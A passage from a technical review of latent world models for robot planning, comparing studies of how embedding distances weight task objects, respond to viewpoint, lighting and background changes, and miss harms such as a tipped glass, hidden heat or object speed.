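Hu and colleagues also prove a guarantee for planning, but it is weak. If the world model predicts perfectly, the chosen plan's squared state error exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

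2s√(M(1 − ρ))

where M is the number of candidates, s is the standard deviation of their squared state errors, and ρ is the correlation between embedding distance and state error among them. With 300 candidates and a correlation of 0.99, the limit is still about 3.5 standard deviations, which leaves room for a poor choice.

*Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* gives further evidence that being able to read the state from an embedding isn't enough for good planning. It compares four versions of LeWorldModel on Push-T. Their probe scores for state and action differed by at most 0.03, but their planning success ranged from 49.3% to 92.7%. The paper's preferred measure is the rank correlation between predicted distance and true cost over random candidate plans. This didn't fully explain success either, since two versions scored 0.42 and 0.41 but succeeded 64.0% and 92.7% of the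 time.

### A distance that rises and then flattens

Bhosikar and colleagues dispute the claim that task state barely influences LeWorldModel's distance on Push-T. They also found a low overall correlation, 0.16 over 6.3 million pairs of scenes. But when they shifted the block or the disc alone by one pixel, the block moved the embedding about three times as much as the disc, which suggests that the block matters a great deal.

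They also took pairs of unrelated scenes and gave the first scene in each pair the block position and angle of the second, leaving the disc where it was. This produced 99% of the average squared distance between the two original scenes. Copying only the block's position produced 90%, only its angle 61%, and only the disc's position 44%.

These percentages add up to far more than 100%, so they aren't shares of the distance. If the embedding added a block part to a disc part, the two figures would total about 100%. Instead, either change alone takes the embedding much of the way to a ceiling. Moving the disc produces 44% if the block stays put, but adds only about one percentage point if the block has already moved. For the same reason, a glass that tips while the mug is still on the table could add little to the distance.

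The ceiling also affects the correlation. Bhosikar and colleagues sorted their pairs by how much the scenes differed in state.

| Pairs of scenes | Median block separation | Median embedding distance | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest 0.1% | 4 pixels | 8.0 | 0.57 |
| Closest 5% | 14 pixels | 18.5 | 0.41 |
| Remaining 95% | 53 pixels | 19.7 | 0.11 |
| All | 51 pixels | 19.7 | 0.16 |

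Among pairs with similar block angles, the correlation was 0.47 up to about 16 pixels of separation and 0.02 beyond that. The task allows the block to be about 9 pixels off, so the distance is useful in the range where the planner makes its last adjustments. It gives almost no information about whether a far-off block has moved a little closer.

A probe can read a position even when the distance is flat. Suppose an encoder divides the table into ten places and uses one number for each, which is 1 if the mug is there and 0 otherwise. A linear probe can multiply the numbers by 1 to 10 in order and add them up to get the mug's place. Nothing but the mug changes this embedding, so the mug has all the metric leverage. But the distance between any two places is √2, whether they are neighbours or at opposite ends of the table. If neighbouring places had some nonzero numbers in common, the distance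 would rise over a short range before flattening, as it does on Push-T.

LeWorldModel's encoding of the block is more complicated and strongly curved. Bhosikar and colleagues compared the direction in which the embedding moves for a tiny shift of the block with the direction for a larger one. The cosine similarity between the two (1 if identical, 0 if perpendicular) was at least 0.90 for shifts of 2 to 4 pixels but only 0.28 for a shift of 32 pixels. Capturing 90% of the response to block movement took 52 of roughly 101 active directions, so there is no single "block direction" whose variance would give the block's weight. Metric leverage applies to fixed directions, so it can't by itself show how much a feature affects the distance when the feature's encoding curves through many directions.

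The training target may account for part of the ceiling. If all 192 directions had the variance of 1 that SIGReg aims for, the average squared distance between unrelated scenes would be 2 × 192 = 384. Its square root is 19.6, close to the measured median of 19.7. With that many independent directions, most random pairs would lie within about 1 of 19.6, which leaves little range for ranking them. This calculation is only suggestive because the real embedding doesn't use all its directions equally.

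A distance that responds to small changes is also a security risk. Bhosikar and colleagues showed that changes to the goal image that are too small for a person to notice can send the planner to the wrong goal.

### When the hand outweighs the object

Robot arms add another difficulty, because the arm usually fills much more of the picture than the object it handles. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, measured the effect on nine object tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. They used a different planner, JEPA-WM, which compares DINOv2 features. In each task they placed the arm and the object independently in 30 arrangements. Depending on the task, moving only the hand by 5 cm increased the distance 2.6 to 14 times as much as leaving only the object off target by the task's success threshold.

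Suppose the ratio is 5 for the mug, and count the cost of leaving it just off target as 1.

| Plan | Mug | Hand | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | just off target | as in the photograph | 1 |
| B | on target | 5 cm from its place in the photograph | 5 |

The planner chooses A, which fails. If the cost grows with the square of the hand's displacement, the planner would choose B only if the hand ended within about 2.2 cm of its position in the photograph. If the designer doesn't care where the hand ends up, the planner is giving up a meaningful change to remove a nuisance one.

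A hand movement smaller than 5 cm would give a lower ratio, but the imbalance isn't specific to DINOv2. The ratio was between 6.3 and 35 with raw pixels, so the imbalance is already present in the images before encoding. Learned features reduced it but rarely removed it. CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, came closest to removing it, weighting the hand and object equally on one task but the hand more heavily on the other eight.

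The object was readable, as LeWorldModel's cube was, and a linear probe located it well from the DINOv2 features. Yet the planner solved none of 72 object episodes, even when the researchers replaced its predictions with the exact simulator. When they kept the same distance and changed only the target, to a frame 20 steps ahead in a successful demonstration, the planner solved 65 of the 72. Over so few steps, copying the recorded hand movement tends to move the object too, so the distance can guide the task without giving the object much weight.

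### Several measurements of one model

Sakib and colleagues also tested LeWorldModel on Push-T. They linked recorded frames into a graph and checked whether the embedding distance correctly identified which of two neighbouring frames was nearer the goal. It did so 91% of the time one link from the goal and 74% of the time six links away. The links partly depend on the model's own embeddings, so they repeated the test using only recorded time. The distance then correctly distinguished a step forward from a step back 96% of the time at 15 simulator steps from the goal, 83% at 30 and 60% at 50.

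The results for the block were much worse. With goals 150 steps ahead, the distance ranked the block's true progress correctly only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 68% for distance along the graph. The planner solved 5% of these episodes and often moved the disc into place but not the block.

The works measured different things on the same task. The state seems to have little influence on the distance and the block seems to dominate it, but the distance barely indicates whether the block is getting closer to its goal.

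| Work | What it compared | Result on Push-T |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | random pairs of frames | rank correlation 0.13 |
| Bhosikar and colleagues | one scene before and after an isolated change | the block shifts the embedding about 3 times as much per pixel as the disc |
| Bhosikar and colleagues | pairs sorted by how far apart they are | rank correlation 0.57 for the closest, 0.11 for most |
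| Sakib and colleagues | frames along recorded routes to distant goals | block progress ranked correctly 54% of the time |
| *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* | 64 random plans for each of 30 pairs of start and goal | rank correlation 0.28 |

Hu and colleagues and Bhosikar and colleagues agree on the overall correlation but disagree about its cause. A correlation near 0.13 could mean that only a few directions in the embedding depend on the state, or that most do but the distance soon stops growing. The swap test makes the second explanation, saturation, the better one on Push-T. If most of the embedding were unrelated to the state, moving the block would leave most of it unchanged, and the swap couldn't produce 99% of the distance.

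This weakens metric leverage as an explanation for Push-T, but Hu and colleagues are still right that the distance doesn't show how far apart two very different scenes are. Saturation may also help explain why SCALE gained only a few points on Push-T. The test goals there were just 25 steps ahead, and the original distance may already work well at that range. Bhosikar and colleagues analyzed the geometry in detail only on Push-T, so low leverage could still explain the zero correlation on Cube.

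The block changes the embedding more than the disc does when each is shifted alone by the same amount, yet the distance ranks the block's progress correctly only 54% of the time. Two facts partly explain this. In a recording, the disc often travels some way before it touches the block, and about three pixels of disc movement shift the embedding as much as one pixel of block movement, so the disc can easily determine which of two neighbouring frames looks closer to the goal. Also, with goals 150 steps ahead, the block may often be more than 16 pixels from its goal position, a range in which its movement barely changes the distance.

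Sakib and colleagues give a different explanation, that a large arm or agent dominates a small object when the distance averages over the whole image. Their Meta-World measurements support this for robot arms, but the isolated shifts for LeWorldModel on Push-T are evidence against it. Breaking down the 54% by the block's distance from its goal would help to decide between the explanations. Saturation should make the ranking good when the block is near its goal and close to guessing when it is far away, whereas dominance by the disc should make the ranking poor at both distances.

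The 0.28 is harder to compare. It includes the world model's prediction errors, which don't affect comparisons of recorded frames. Its measure of true cost also combines seven simulator values without rescaling them. Positions run up to 512, but the block's angle is in radians, so a 20-degree error counts as only 0.35 and hardly affects the ranking. The 0.28 also comes from a differently trained copy of LeWorldModel, which solved 49.3% of its Push-T episodes, whereas the released version solved 87% in tests by Bhosikar and colleagues. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from differences between trained copies.

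### An encoder that loses nothing

If the embedding already contains the information and the distance just weights it wrongly, keeping more information shouldn't solve the problem. The world model in *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests this quite directly. A normalizing flow is a network whose every step is reversible, so each image has its own embedding and the network can recover the image exactly. The encoder therefore can't drop a feature the way the predictive encoders for Pong dropped the bats. Its embedding is much larger, though, with 27,648 numbers compared with 192 for LeWorldModel.

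The model learns by making the recorded next image as probable as possible. With z for embeddings and a for the action, that probability density is

p(next image) = p(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ) · |det J|

where |det J| measures how much the encoder stretches or squeezes volume around the image. Suppose the encoder now multiplies one of its numbers by ten, and the predictor scales its forecast and its uncertainty for that number to match. The density of the embedding falls to a tenth and the volume factor rises tenfold, so the product stays the same. The training objective therefore doesn't determine how much that number should count.

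The distance depends on the scale the encoder gives each number. Suppose one plan gets the mug's number right but leaves the hand's number off by 3, and another gets the hand's number right but leaves the mug's off by 2. Their squared distances are 9 and 4, so the planner chooses the second. If the encoder multiplies the mug's number by ten, the squared distances become 9 and 400, and the planner chooses the first. The decoder divides the mug's number by ten, so both images come out exactly as before.

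Li and colleagues set the weights by adding inverse-dynamics training, so that the action could also be inferred from the embeddings. The model succeeded on Push-T 86% of the time with this training and 34% without it. Each figure comes from one training run, but the gap is large. Both encoders are invertible, so lost information can't be the cause. The extra training may have improved the distance, made the embedding easier to predict, or both.

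Training on likelihood alone was enough when the planner didn't use the distance. For the video game Flappy Bird, Li and colleagues froze a model trained this way, then trained small networks on its predictor to estimate reward and whether the game would end. Using those estimates, the planner passed 100 pipes in all ten test games. The small networks could learn which features mattered, as a probe does.

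In a separate test, a simulated robot had to put a white mug on a plate. In each of 50 scenes, the model chose from 50 candidate action sequences by their predicted distance to the goal image, and it picked a successful one 46% of the time. When Li and colleagues removed prediction errors by using the simulator's actual endings, this rose only to 54%. In one scene, the sequence with the smallest distance failed and the fourth-ranked one succeeded. A sequence can put the mug on the plate and still end in a scene that looks unlike the goal image.

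## Do these distances ignore viewpoint, lighting and background in practice?

The nudged camera and the dimmed lamp could make planning fail in several ways. They may add to the distance even when the mug is in the right place. They may also change how the encoder responds to the mug, so that the distance no longer reflects the mug's position. Or the distance may work as before while the predictor mispredicts the effects of the robot's actions. A success rate doesn't distinguish between these failures, so the most informative tests also examine the encoder or the predictor.

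### Moving the camera

*V-JEPA 2*'s sensitivity to camera position apparently comes from the predictor and its estimate of the arm's axes, not from the distance. In many views the robot's base is out of frame, so the image doesn't contain enough information to determine those axes.

Suppose moving the camera makes the predictor wrong about the direction of motion by an angle θ. When the planner aims a short step of length s straight at the goal, the hand gets closer by only about s cos θ. At 30 degrees the hand still makes 87% of the intended progress, and because the robot plans again after every step, it should arrive only a little late. At 90 degrees the hand makes no progress, and beyond that it moves away. Retaking the goal photograph with the moved camera doesn't fix this. The distance would then compare two pictures from the same viewpoint, but the arm could still go the wrong way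 because the predictor's error would remain.

All the experiments used one camera position, so the success rates don't show what happens if the camera moves after somebody takes the goal picture. Even at a good position, the distance was only roughly right. In one reaching test, the correct movement was 10 cm along one axis, but the predicted distance was smallest for a movement of about 5 cm. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026), a later system in the same line, is tested on a benchmark that shifts viewpoint and lighting, among other things. But it outputs actions directly from a learned policy, so its results don't test a goal-embedding distance.

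Training on several views makes the distance less sensitive to camera angle, which is why the pouring arm could learn from a demonstration filmed at another angle. That arm learned its movements by practice, so it didn't need a predictor to infer its axes from a picture. A planner that relies on such a predictor would need an encoder that captures where the hand is relative to the robot's base, whatever the view. If the base is out of frame, one picture may not contain enough information for that, and no choice of training pairs can add it. This is an inference from how the two methods work, not a measured result.

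### Changing the light and the colours

*Stuck in Place* (Lee, Lee and Choi, 2026) reports a more controlled test on Push-T. The researchers trained a JEPA only on normal pictures of the task, then at test time blurred the pictures, darkened them, added black and white specks to 1% of the pixels, or painted the disc, the goal region or the block red. An attempt succeeded if the position error was below 20 pixels and the block's angle was within 20 degrees of the goal.

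They compared the unmodified planner with two remedies. Their own, Unstick-Mem, trains the model further on the planner's attempts with normal pictures. During an attempt, it also stores the model's recent prediction errors and uses them to correct similar predictions. The other remedy, from *AdaJEPA* (2026), updates some of the model's weights after every executed action sequence. *AdaJEPA* also supplied the model. Each figure below is an average over 150 episodes.

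| Pictures | Unmodified planner | Unstick-Mem | AdaJEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 64.0% | 80.7% | 84.0% |
| Blurred | 56.0% | 76.7% | 86.0% |
| Specks | 64.7% | 74.0% | 82.7% |
| Slightly darker | 63.3% | 78.0% | 83.3% |
| Red disc | 44.0% | 62.0% | 59.3% |
| Red goal region | 34.7% | 38.7% | 49.3% |
| Red block | 11.3% | 11.3% | 8.7% |

Slightly darkening the image changes nearly every pixel but made no clear difference to planning, while painting the block red changes a small part of the image and ruined planning. A pixel distance would rank the darkening as the larger change. The encoder has learned to discount some changes, but not others that a person would consider just as trivial.

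The unmodified planner also failed in 36% of episodes with normal pictures. Nearly all those failures were stalls, in which the block stayed put while the model predicted progress. Lee and colleagues examined stalls on normal pictures by scoring plans on both the predicted frames and the frames the simulator produced. Where a single simple push would have succeeded, the planning cost was lower for that push than for staying put in 77% of cases when computed from the simulator's frames, but in none when computed from predicted frames. In most of these cases, then, the distance could have picked a good plan if the predictions had been accurate. In the other 23%, the distance itself was at fault.

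Stalls also made up at least 96% of the failures with blur, specks, slight darkening and a red disc. The predictor is therefore the more likely cause there too, though the comparison with simulator frames covered only normal pictures. Under blur, Unstick-Mem raised success from 56.0% to 76.7% with an encoder that had never trained on blurred pictures, so the distance must have remained usable.

With the red block, by contrast, the disc kept moving and the model didn't predict progress. A linear probe could still find the block's position, but the share of variation in the block's angle that it explained fell from 0.95 to 0.49. With much stronger darkening, that share fell to 0.37. Lee and colleagues conclude that the planning cost largely ignores the angle in these conditions. Neither remedy helped with the red block. A colour change that the designer considers a nuisance had made the distance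 insensitive to a meaningful change. Measuring the distance between a normal and a red block at the same angle wouldn't reveal this failure.

The failures with the red goal region are harder to explain. Stalls made up 93% of them, which suggests a problem in the predictor, but correcting the predictions gained only four points. Updating the weights gained about 15 points, but those updates change both the predictor and the encoder's final layer, so the gain doesn't identify the cause.

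### A wooden table behind the task

The altered pictures in those tests did not appear in the model's training data. Karmann and colleagues instead varied the background during training, replacing the plain backgrounds of LeWorldModel's four standard tasks with photographs of wood. Each episode kept its own section of the wood texture throughout, so the wood is the kind of slow feature that predictive training favours. They trained each model on these pictures and gave it goals 25 steps ahead.

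| Task | LeWorldModel | LeWM-Flat | Inverse dynamics | MotionJEPA | MotionJEPA with inverse dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 43.6% | 55.2% | 76.0% | 78.0% | 80.8% |
| Push-T | 4.0% | 14.4% | 83.6% | 78.4% | 82.4% |
| Reacher | 5.2% | 49.2% | 49.2% | 71.2% | 82.4% |
| Two-Room | 28.8% | 48.0% | 100.0% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Average | 20.4% | 41.7% | 77.2% | 81.8% | 86.4% |

LeWM-Flat is LeWorldModel with SIGReg applied to frames from all time steps together and with a larger weight. For a rough comparison, Hu and colleagues measured 63.9% for LeWorldModel on Push-T with a plain background, and 78.8% on Reacher. They used a different planner, so the gap doesn't exactly measure the effect of the wood background, but the drop to 4.0% and 5.2% is too large to attribute to the planner.

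MotionJEPA, the remedy that Karmann and colleagues propose, starts by subtracting each frame from the next. Wood that looks the same in both frames disappears, while a moving mug leaves a mark where it was and another where it is now. A second encoder h turns this difference image into a vector dₜ = h(oₜ₊₁ − oₜ), and a small network q has to predict that vector from the embeddings of the two frames. With z for embeddings, the loss is

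L = E‖p(zₜ, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁‖² + 0.5 · E‖q(zₜ, zₜ₊₁) − dₜ‖² + 0.25 · SIGReg(z) + 2 · SIGReg(d)

The last term prevents h from giving every difference image the same vector. The network q can therefore succeed only if the embeddings contain information about what moved. Unlike inverse dynamics, this loss needs no recorded actions, although the world model still uses them to predict.

Probes show what information the encoders kept. The table gives average errors for nonlinear probes, with positions in each simulator's own units. Positions on Push-T go up to 512.

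| Quantity | LeWorldModel | LeWM-Flat | Inverse dynamics | MotionJEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, disc position | 121 | 56 | 3.7 | 8.6 |
| Push-T, block position | 74 | 29 | 18 | 18 |
| Push-T, block angle | 45° | 24° | 24° | 23° |
| Two-Room, agent position | 45 | 37 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| Reacher, fingertip position | 0.126 | 0.074 | 0.166 | 0.006 |
| Reacher, target position | 0.052 | 0.121 | 0.125 | 0.046 |

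LeWorldModel's embedding retained little information about the disc and the block, so neither the distance nor the predictor could use them. On Push-T, the disc seems to matter most for success. LeWM-Flat and inverse dynamics had almost the same error for the block's angle but very different errors for the disc's position, and they solved 14.4% and 83.6% of episodes respectively. Inverse dynamics lost the Reacher target, which stays still during an episode, as it had lost the stationary dot in the three-dot experiment. MotionJEPA kept both the target and the moving arm.

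However, the probes don't explain every result. On Reacher, the inverse-dynamics encoder located the fingertip less accurately than LeWorldModel's encoder, yet it solved 49.2% of episodes, compared with 5.2% for LeWorldModel. On Push-T, MotionJEPA's success fell to 28.0% with goals 50 steps ahead, so long plans still have other problems after the effect of the background is removed.

The training loss may not show that an embedding has lost important information. In the dinosaur game, LeWorldModel's probe error for the dinosaur fell to about 0.1 and then rose back to 1.0, the error from always guessing the average, but this change was not visible in the loss curve.

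The experiment doesn't show whether the distance ignores a change of background, because the current picture and the goal picture presumably show the same wood. MotionJEPA may not handle a background that has changed since the goal picture was taken, such as a table with a new tablecloth. When Karmann and colleagues trained a decoder to rebuild pictures from its embeddings, the pictures lost most of the fine wood grain but kept the broad look of the background. They consider keeping the background desirable, because a static background can contain goals or obstacles.

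### Backgrounds that change or move

The JEPAs in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* coped with noise that changed at every frame, but they had trained on it. Distractors may also first appear after training. In *JEPA-Bisim*, Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026) tested DINO-WM on PointMaze and Push-T with new backgrounds and visual distractors and found that it became less robust. They also attribute this to slow features, although the mechanism probably differs from LeWorldModel's. DINO-WM's encoder is frozen and wasn't trained on these tasks, so the wood, or its equivalent in these tasks, can't have displaced the block during training. More likely, the features contain both the objects and the background, and a new background disturbs the distance or the predictor. Adding an encoder that groups states by how they respond to actions improved robustness in all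 the tests.

In an earlier study, *Learning Domain Invariant Representations in Goal-conditioned Block MDPs*, Han, Zheng and colleagues (2021) tested a distance much like the designer's. They trained Skew-Fit, a method that rewards a simulated arm with the negative distance between autoencoder codes, in three fixed settings. They then tested it with unfamiliar backgrounds, desk surfaces and object appearances, and with videos playing in the background. The table shows the average error at the end of training, where lower is better. The reference column comes from Skew-Fit agents trained in a single setting.

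| Task and measure | Single-setting reference | Skew-Fit, new settings | Skew-Fit with distorted training images, new settings | Their method, new settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, hand distance | 0.055 | 0.111 | 0.105 | 0.076 |
| Door, angle difference | 0.057 | 0.194 | 0.162 | 0.106 |
| Push, puck distance | 0.054 | 0.086 | 0.082 | 0.069 |
| Pickup, object distance | 0.020 | 0.037 | 0.040 | 0.028 |

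In new settings, Skew-Fit's error was 1.6 to 3.4 times the reference. Distorting the training images helped little, but the researchers' method closed somewhat more than half of the gap. It replays the same actions in every training setting, so frames from the same time step show nearly the same state in different surroundings. Training then pulls those frames' embeddings together, much as time-contrastive training does with two cameras. As with the pouring robot, the encoder fed both the reward and the policy, so the improvement can't be credited to the distance alone.

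### A constant embedding passes every nuisance test

Han and colleagues define the encoder they want by a two-way condition. Write xₑ(s) for the picture of state s in setting e. An encoder f has "perfect alignment" if, for any two settings e and e′,

f(xₑ(s)) = f(xₑ′(s′)) exactly when s = s′

An encoder must give pictures of the same state a shared embedding that differs from the embeddings of other states. If sharing were the only requirement, the encoder could meet it by giving every picture the same vector. It would then ignore the camera, the lamp and the background, but it would also ignore the mug, so every plan would get the same score. Han and colleagues point out that such an encoder reduces their alignment loss to zero, so they add a term that pushes the embeddings of different frames apart.

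Their measure of invariance has the same weakness. It is the average of

‖f(xₑ(s)) − f(xₑ′(s))‖ ÷ ‖f(xₑ(s))‖

and any constant vector other than zero gets a perfect score of 0. They guarded against this by also checking the reconstructed pictures and the agent's performance. Dividing instead by the typical distance between unrelated scenes gives 0 ÷ 0 for a constant encoder, which at least exposes the problem. But an encoder that registers only the robot's hand would still pass, with a small ratio for the lamp and an equally small one for the mug. A designer has to test the meaningful changes too.

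Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, ran such a two-sided test on a reward called DiTaR. It is a video reward, not a goal-embedding distance. Instead of a goal picture it uses a written instruction, the current five-frame clip and the frames just before that clip. A network tries to recover the clip's embedding from a noisy copy, with the help of the earlier frames and the instruction. If eₜ is the average squared error, the reward is

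rₜ = exp(−eₜ) − exp(−eₜ₋₄)

The robot receives a reward when its behaviour fits the learned course of the task better than it did four steps earlier. For example, if the error falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the reward is 0.74 − 0.61 = 0.13.

Li and colleagues tested sensitivity by scrambling the order of events in videos of successful demonstrations, which should lower the reward. They tested invariance by changing the camera or the lighting but not the events, which should leave the reward unchanged. They ran the same tests on VIPER, which rewards frames that are probable under a video model, and on ReWiND, which estimates progress. The first two rows show the signed change in reward, and the others show only its size.

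| Alteration | DiTaR, simulated | VIPER, simulated | ReWiND, simulated | DiTaR, real | VIPER, real | ReWiND, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring frames shuffled | −22.2% | −10.2% | +0.1% | −3.2% | −10.0% | +0.2% |
| Longer chunks shuffled | −28.9% | −9.3% | −15.9% | −7.0% | −11.8% | +19.1% |
| Camera moved | 24.3% | 44.6% | 59.5% | 4.2% | 10.2% | 60.8% |
| Camera turned by 8° | 28.3% | 40.9% | 55.0% | 4.3% | 16.1% | 30.0% |
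| Strong lighting change | 19.4% | 49.7% | 30.1% | 1.6% | 29.5% | 10.2% |

A designer who tested only lighting on the real videos would choose ReWiND over VIPER, because ReWiND's reward changed by 10.2% and VIPER's by 29.5%. But ReWiND's reward rose by 19.1% when the chunks were out of order. Testing only the order of events would also mislead, by favoring VIPER over DiTaR. VIPER responded more strongly to shuffled real videos, but it also responded far more to lighting.

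DiTaR has the best balance of the three, though its invariance is only relative. In simulation, turning the camera by 8 degrees changed its reward about as much as shuffling the chunks. The gap was a little wider on real videos, at 4.3% compared with 7.0%. The sensitivity test is also narrow, because a scrambled video shows the same mug and upright glass as the original. A reward can therefore pass the test even if it doesn't change when the glass tips.

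Further tests disturbed the frame order in other ways, using 16 demonstrations from each of two sets of real robot videos. Duplicating frames, as if the robot had stood still, lowered DiTaR's reward by 21.1% and 26.4% but raised VIPER's by 7.0% and 5.3%. When the videos drifted backwards, as if the robot were undoing some of its work, DiTaR's reward fell by only 2.4% and 1.6%.

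## Can a distance ignore harmful changes the designer cared about?

Shuffled videos and repainted blocks test how a reward or a distance responds to things that are part of the task. The glass beside the arm's path isn't part of the task, but the designer still wants it to stay upright. Whether the planner leaves it standing depends on how much its fall would add to the distance and how much a plan that knocks it over would reduce the distance in other ways.

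### When tipping the glass is the cheaper plan

Let a be the scene with the mug on the shelf and the glass upright, and b the same scene with the glass on its side. If f(a) = f(b), then

d(a, g) = ‖f(a) − f(g)‖ = ‖f(b) − f(g)‖ = d(b, g)

for every goal image g. A better photograph can't fix this, because no photograph separates the two scenes. The converse also holds. If a and b are equally far from every possible goal image, they are equally far from a itself. The distance from a to a is zero, so f(b) has to equal f(a). The planner is therefore indifferent for every goal exactly when the embeddings coincide.

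The planner then chooses between the tied routes on other grounds. If it also penalizes effort or time, it takes the shorter route, which may lead through the glass. Without such a penalty, it may still choose the quicker route, because it plans only a fixed number of steps ahead and the quicker route brings the mug closer to the shelf in that time.

Now suppose the embeddings differ a little, so that tipping the glass adds 0.3 to the cost. The numbers are invented.

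| Plan | Mug | Glass | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | on the shelf, adds 0 | tipped, adds 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Detour around the glass | slightly short, adds 0.5 | upright, adds 0 | 0.5 |

The planner tips the glass even though the fall increases the distance. It accepts a harm whenever the plan lowers the cost elsewhere by more than the harm raises it. Even a tiny net reduction is enough, because the cross-entropy method only ranks the plans. The planner that Singh tested keeps the best 30 of 300 action sequences in each round. If 30 sequences go straight across at a cost of 0.3 and the other 270 have a cost of 0.5, the planner keeps only the straight ones. It would keep the same 30 if the others had a cost of 0.301.

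The detour's extra cost is temporary, because the robot replans and can take the mug the rest of the way, but the fallen glass keeps adding 0.3. A planner that looked far enough ahead would choose the detour, because its final cost is 0 rather than 0.3. Singh's planner looked 25 simulator steps ahead, even for goals 100 steps away. If the two embeddings are the same, however, a longer horizon doesn't help, because both plans end at 0.

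The planner causes damage, such as tipping a glass, only if the better-scoring route happens to involve it. This is also an argument rather than an observation, because no published experiment appears to break, spill or displace an object outside the task and then measure how a goal-embedding distance changes. The nearest evidence comes from tests of what pictures and embeddings leave out, and from safety filters that use labelled failures or pictures of failures.

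### Why a harm may be missing

| Reason | Example | Does the picture contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never seen in training | A glass shatters, but no training video includes broken glass | Yes |
| Small in the image | A thin crack runs down the mug | Yes, in a few pixels |
| Hidden from the camera | A pan overheats | Barely or not at all |
| Invisible in a single frame | The mug reaches the shelf too fast to stop | No |

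A different encoder could detect the shattered glass and the crack from the same picture. The robot needs another sensor to detect the pan's heat, and either another sensor or more than one frame to detect the mug's speed.

The distance might respond strongly to a kind of damage that no training video contains, since shards look unlike anything else on the table. But learned distances can go wrong even on mildly unfamiliar inputs. Singh trained a small network to estimate how many steps separate two frames, using only embeddings of real pictures. With LeWorldModel's released weights, its average error was 10.4 frames when both embeddings came from real pictures and 18.0 when one came from the predictor. When training also included predicted embeddings, the errors fell to 7.4 and 8.2. A shattered glass probably departs further from the training data than the predicted embeddings did.

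The evidence on small harms is also indirect. A robot's hand tends to affect the distance more than the object it handles does, partly because the hand fills more of the picture, so a thin crack in the object probably changes the distance very little. No test seems to vary the size of the damage and measure how the distance changes.

### Hot wax and hidden rice

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, studied harms that a camera can't detect. In one task, a real arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. They trained one world model on colour pictures and another on colour and infrared pictures. Each model had a safety filter that could take over from the robot's usual controller when it predicted a failure. In 20 trials, the filter with infrared always lifted the pan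 in time, while the filter with colour pictures alone failed in 85% of trials.

These filters learned from labelled failures, which a goal-embedding distance doesn't have. Even with those labels, the colour pictures contained too little information about whether the wax was too hot. Kim and colleagues estimated that an embedding removes 22% of that uncertainty with colour pictures and 80% with infrared. Colour helps a little because hot wax has often visibly melted. A goal photograph of the pan has the same limitation, so it is a poor way to specify wax at a safe temperature.

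In the other task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. Rice on the plate is easy to see, and the colour embedding removed 96% of the uncertainty about whether a spill had happened. Predicting a spill was much harder. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model predicted a less than 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. With a touch sensor on the gripper, the model made this mistake for only one sequence.

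A planner uses the goal distance to score predicted endings. Even if rice on the plate raises that distance steeply, the planner can't reject a plan that leaves rice there when the predicted ending shows a clean plate.

### Arriving at rest or at speed

A sharp still picture contains no direct information about speed. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen in a Frame*, turn this into a short proof. Let q be the arrangement of the scene, meaning where everything is and which way it is turned. A renderer without motion blur draws the picture from q alone, so o = r(q), and the embedding is

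f(o) = f(r(q))

Velocity doesn't appear on the right-hand side. Unless the arrangement determines the velocity, no encoder, however large, can recover it from a single picture, including the goal image. If the planning cost is the squared distance between the final embedding and f(g), it has the same value for every state with the same arrangement. A mug standing on the shelf and a mug sliding along it at half a metre per second, about to fall off the end, both have a planning cost of zero if they match the goal photograph at that instant.

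The result doesn't cover every camera or planner. Real cameras blur fast movement, so their pictures can contain some information about speed. A planner could also score the frames after arrival, and a sliding mug would then get a worse score because it would no longer match the photograph. A robot that overshoots can replan and come back, but this doesn't help if the mug has already fallen.

Zhang and colleagues also ran linear probes on LeWorldModel's released weights for four tasks. The probes explained about 94 to 98% of the variation in position, but did no better than chance on velocity. They also failed to recover velocity from three consecutive frames. The proof doesn't predict this failure, because three positions normally reveal a velocity. The recordings may partly explain it. Push-T has such heavy damping that objects hardly coast, and the Reacher recordings use random forces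 that change the velocity faster than the frames can capture.

In the stop-at-goal test, the planner has to reach the goal and stop there, replanning as it goes. The test uses simulated systems where momentum matters: a freely moving ball, a pendulum and a cart with a pole on it. The researchers compared a model that takes one frame as input with TI-JEPA, their remedy, which adds a motion code computed from the differences between recent frames' embeddings. The success rates come from a separate comparison, whose baseline also lacks the motion code.

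| System | Final distance to goal, one frame | Final distance to goal, TI-JEPA | Success, baseline | Success, TI-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.230 | 0.178 | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| Pendulum | 0.647 | 0.292 | 41% | 27% |
| Cart and pole | 0.490 | 0.178 | 11% | 20% |

The motion code brought all three systems closer to the goal, but most attempts still failed. On the pendulum, TI-JEPA succeeded less often than the baseline. A recurrent model, which carries information forward from frame to frame, had the highest success rates on the ball (7%) and the pendulum (52%).

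The test doesn't isolate the effect of the goal image either. A single frame doesn't show how fast objects are moving at the start, so a model given only one frame makes worse predictions whatever the goal is. TI-JEPA also didn't improve planning on Push-T, which is unsurprising because objects hardly coast in that task. The proof doesn't depend on these results, but no one has measured how much harm the blind spot causes for real robots.

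### Different scenes, same embedding

A crack or a shattered glass does appear in the picture, so the encoder could register it. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, gave early evidence that trained networks can merge pictures that people see as entirely different. They looked for a changed image x* that satisfies

G(x*) = G(x) and J(x*) ≠ J(x)

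where G is the network's output, or one of its layers, and J is a human's judgement of what the picture contains.

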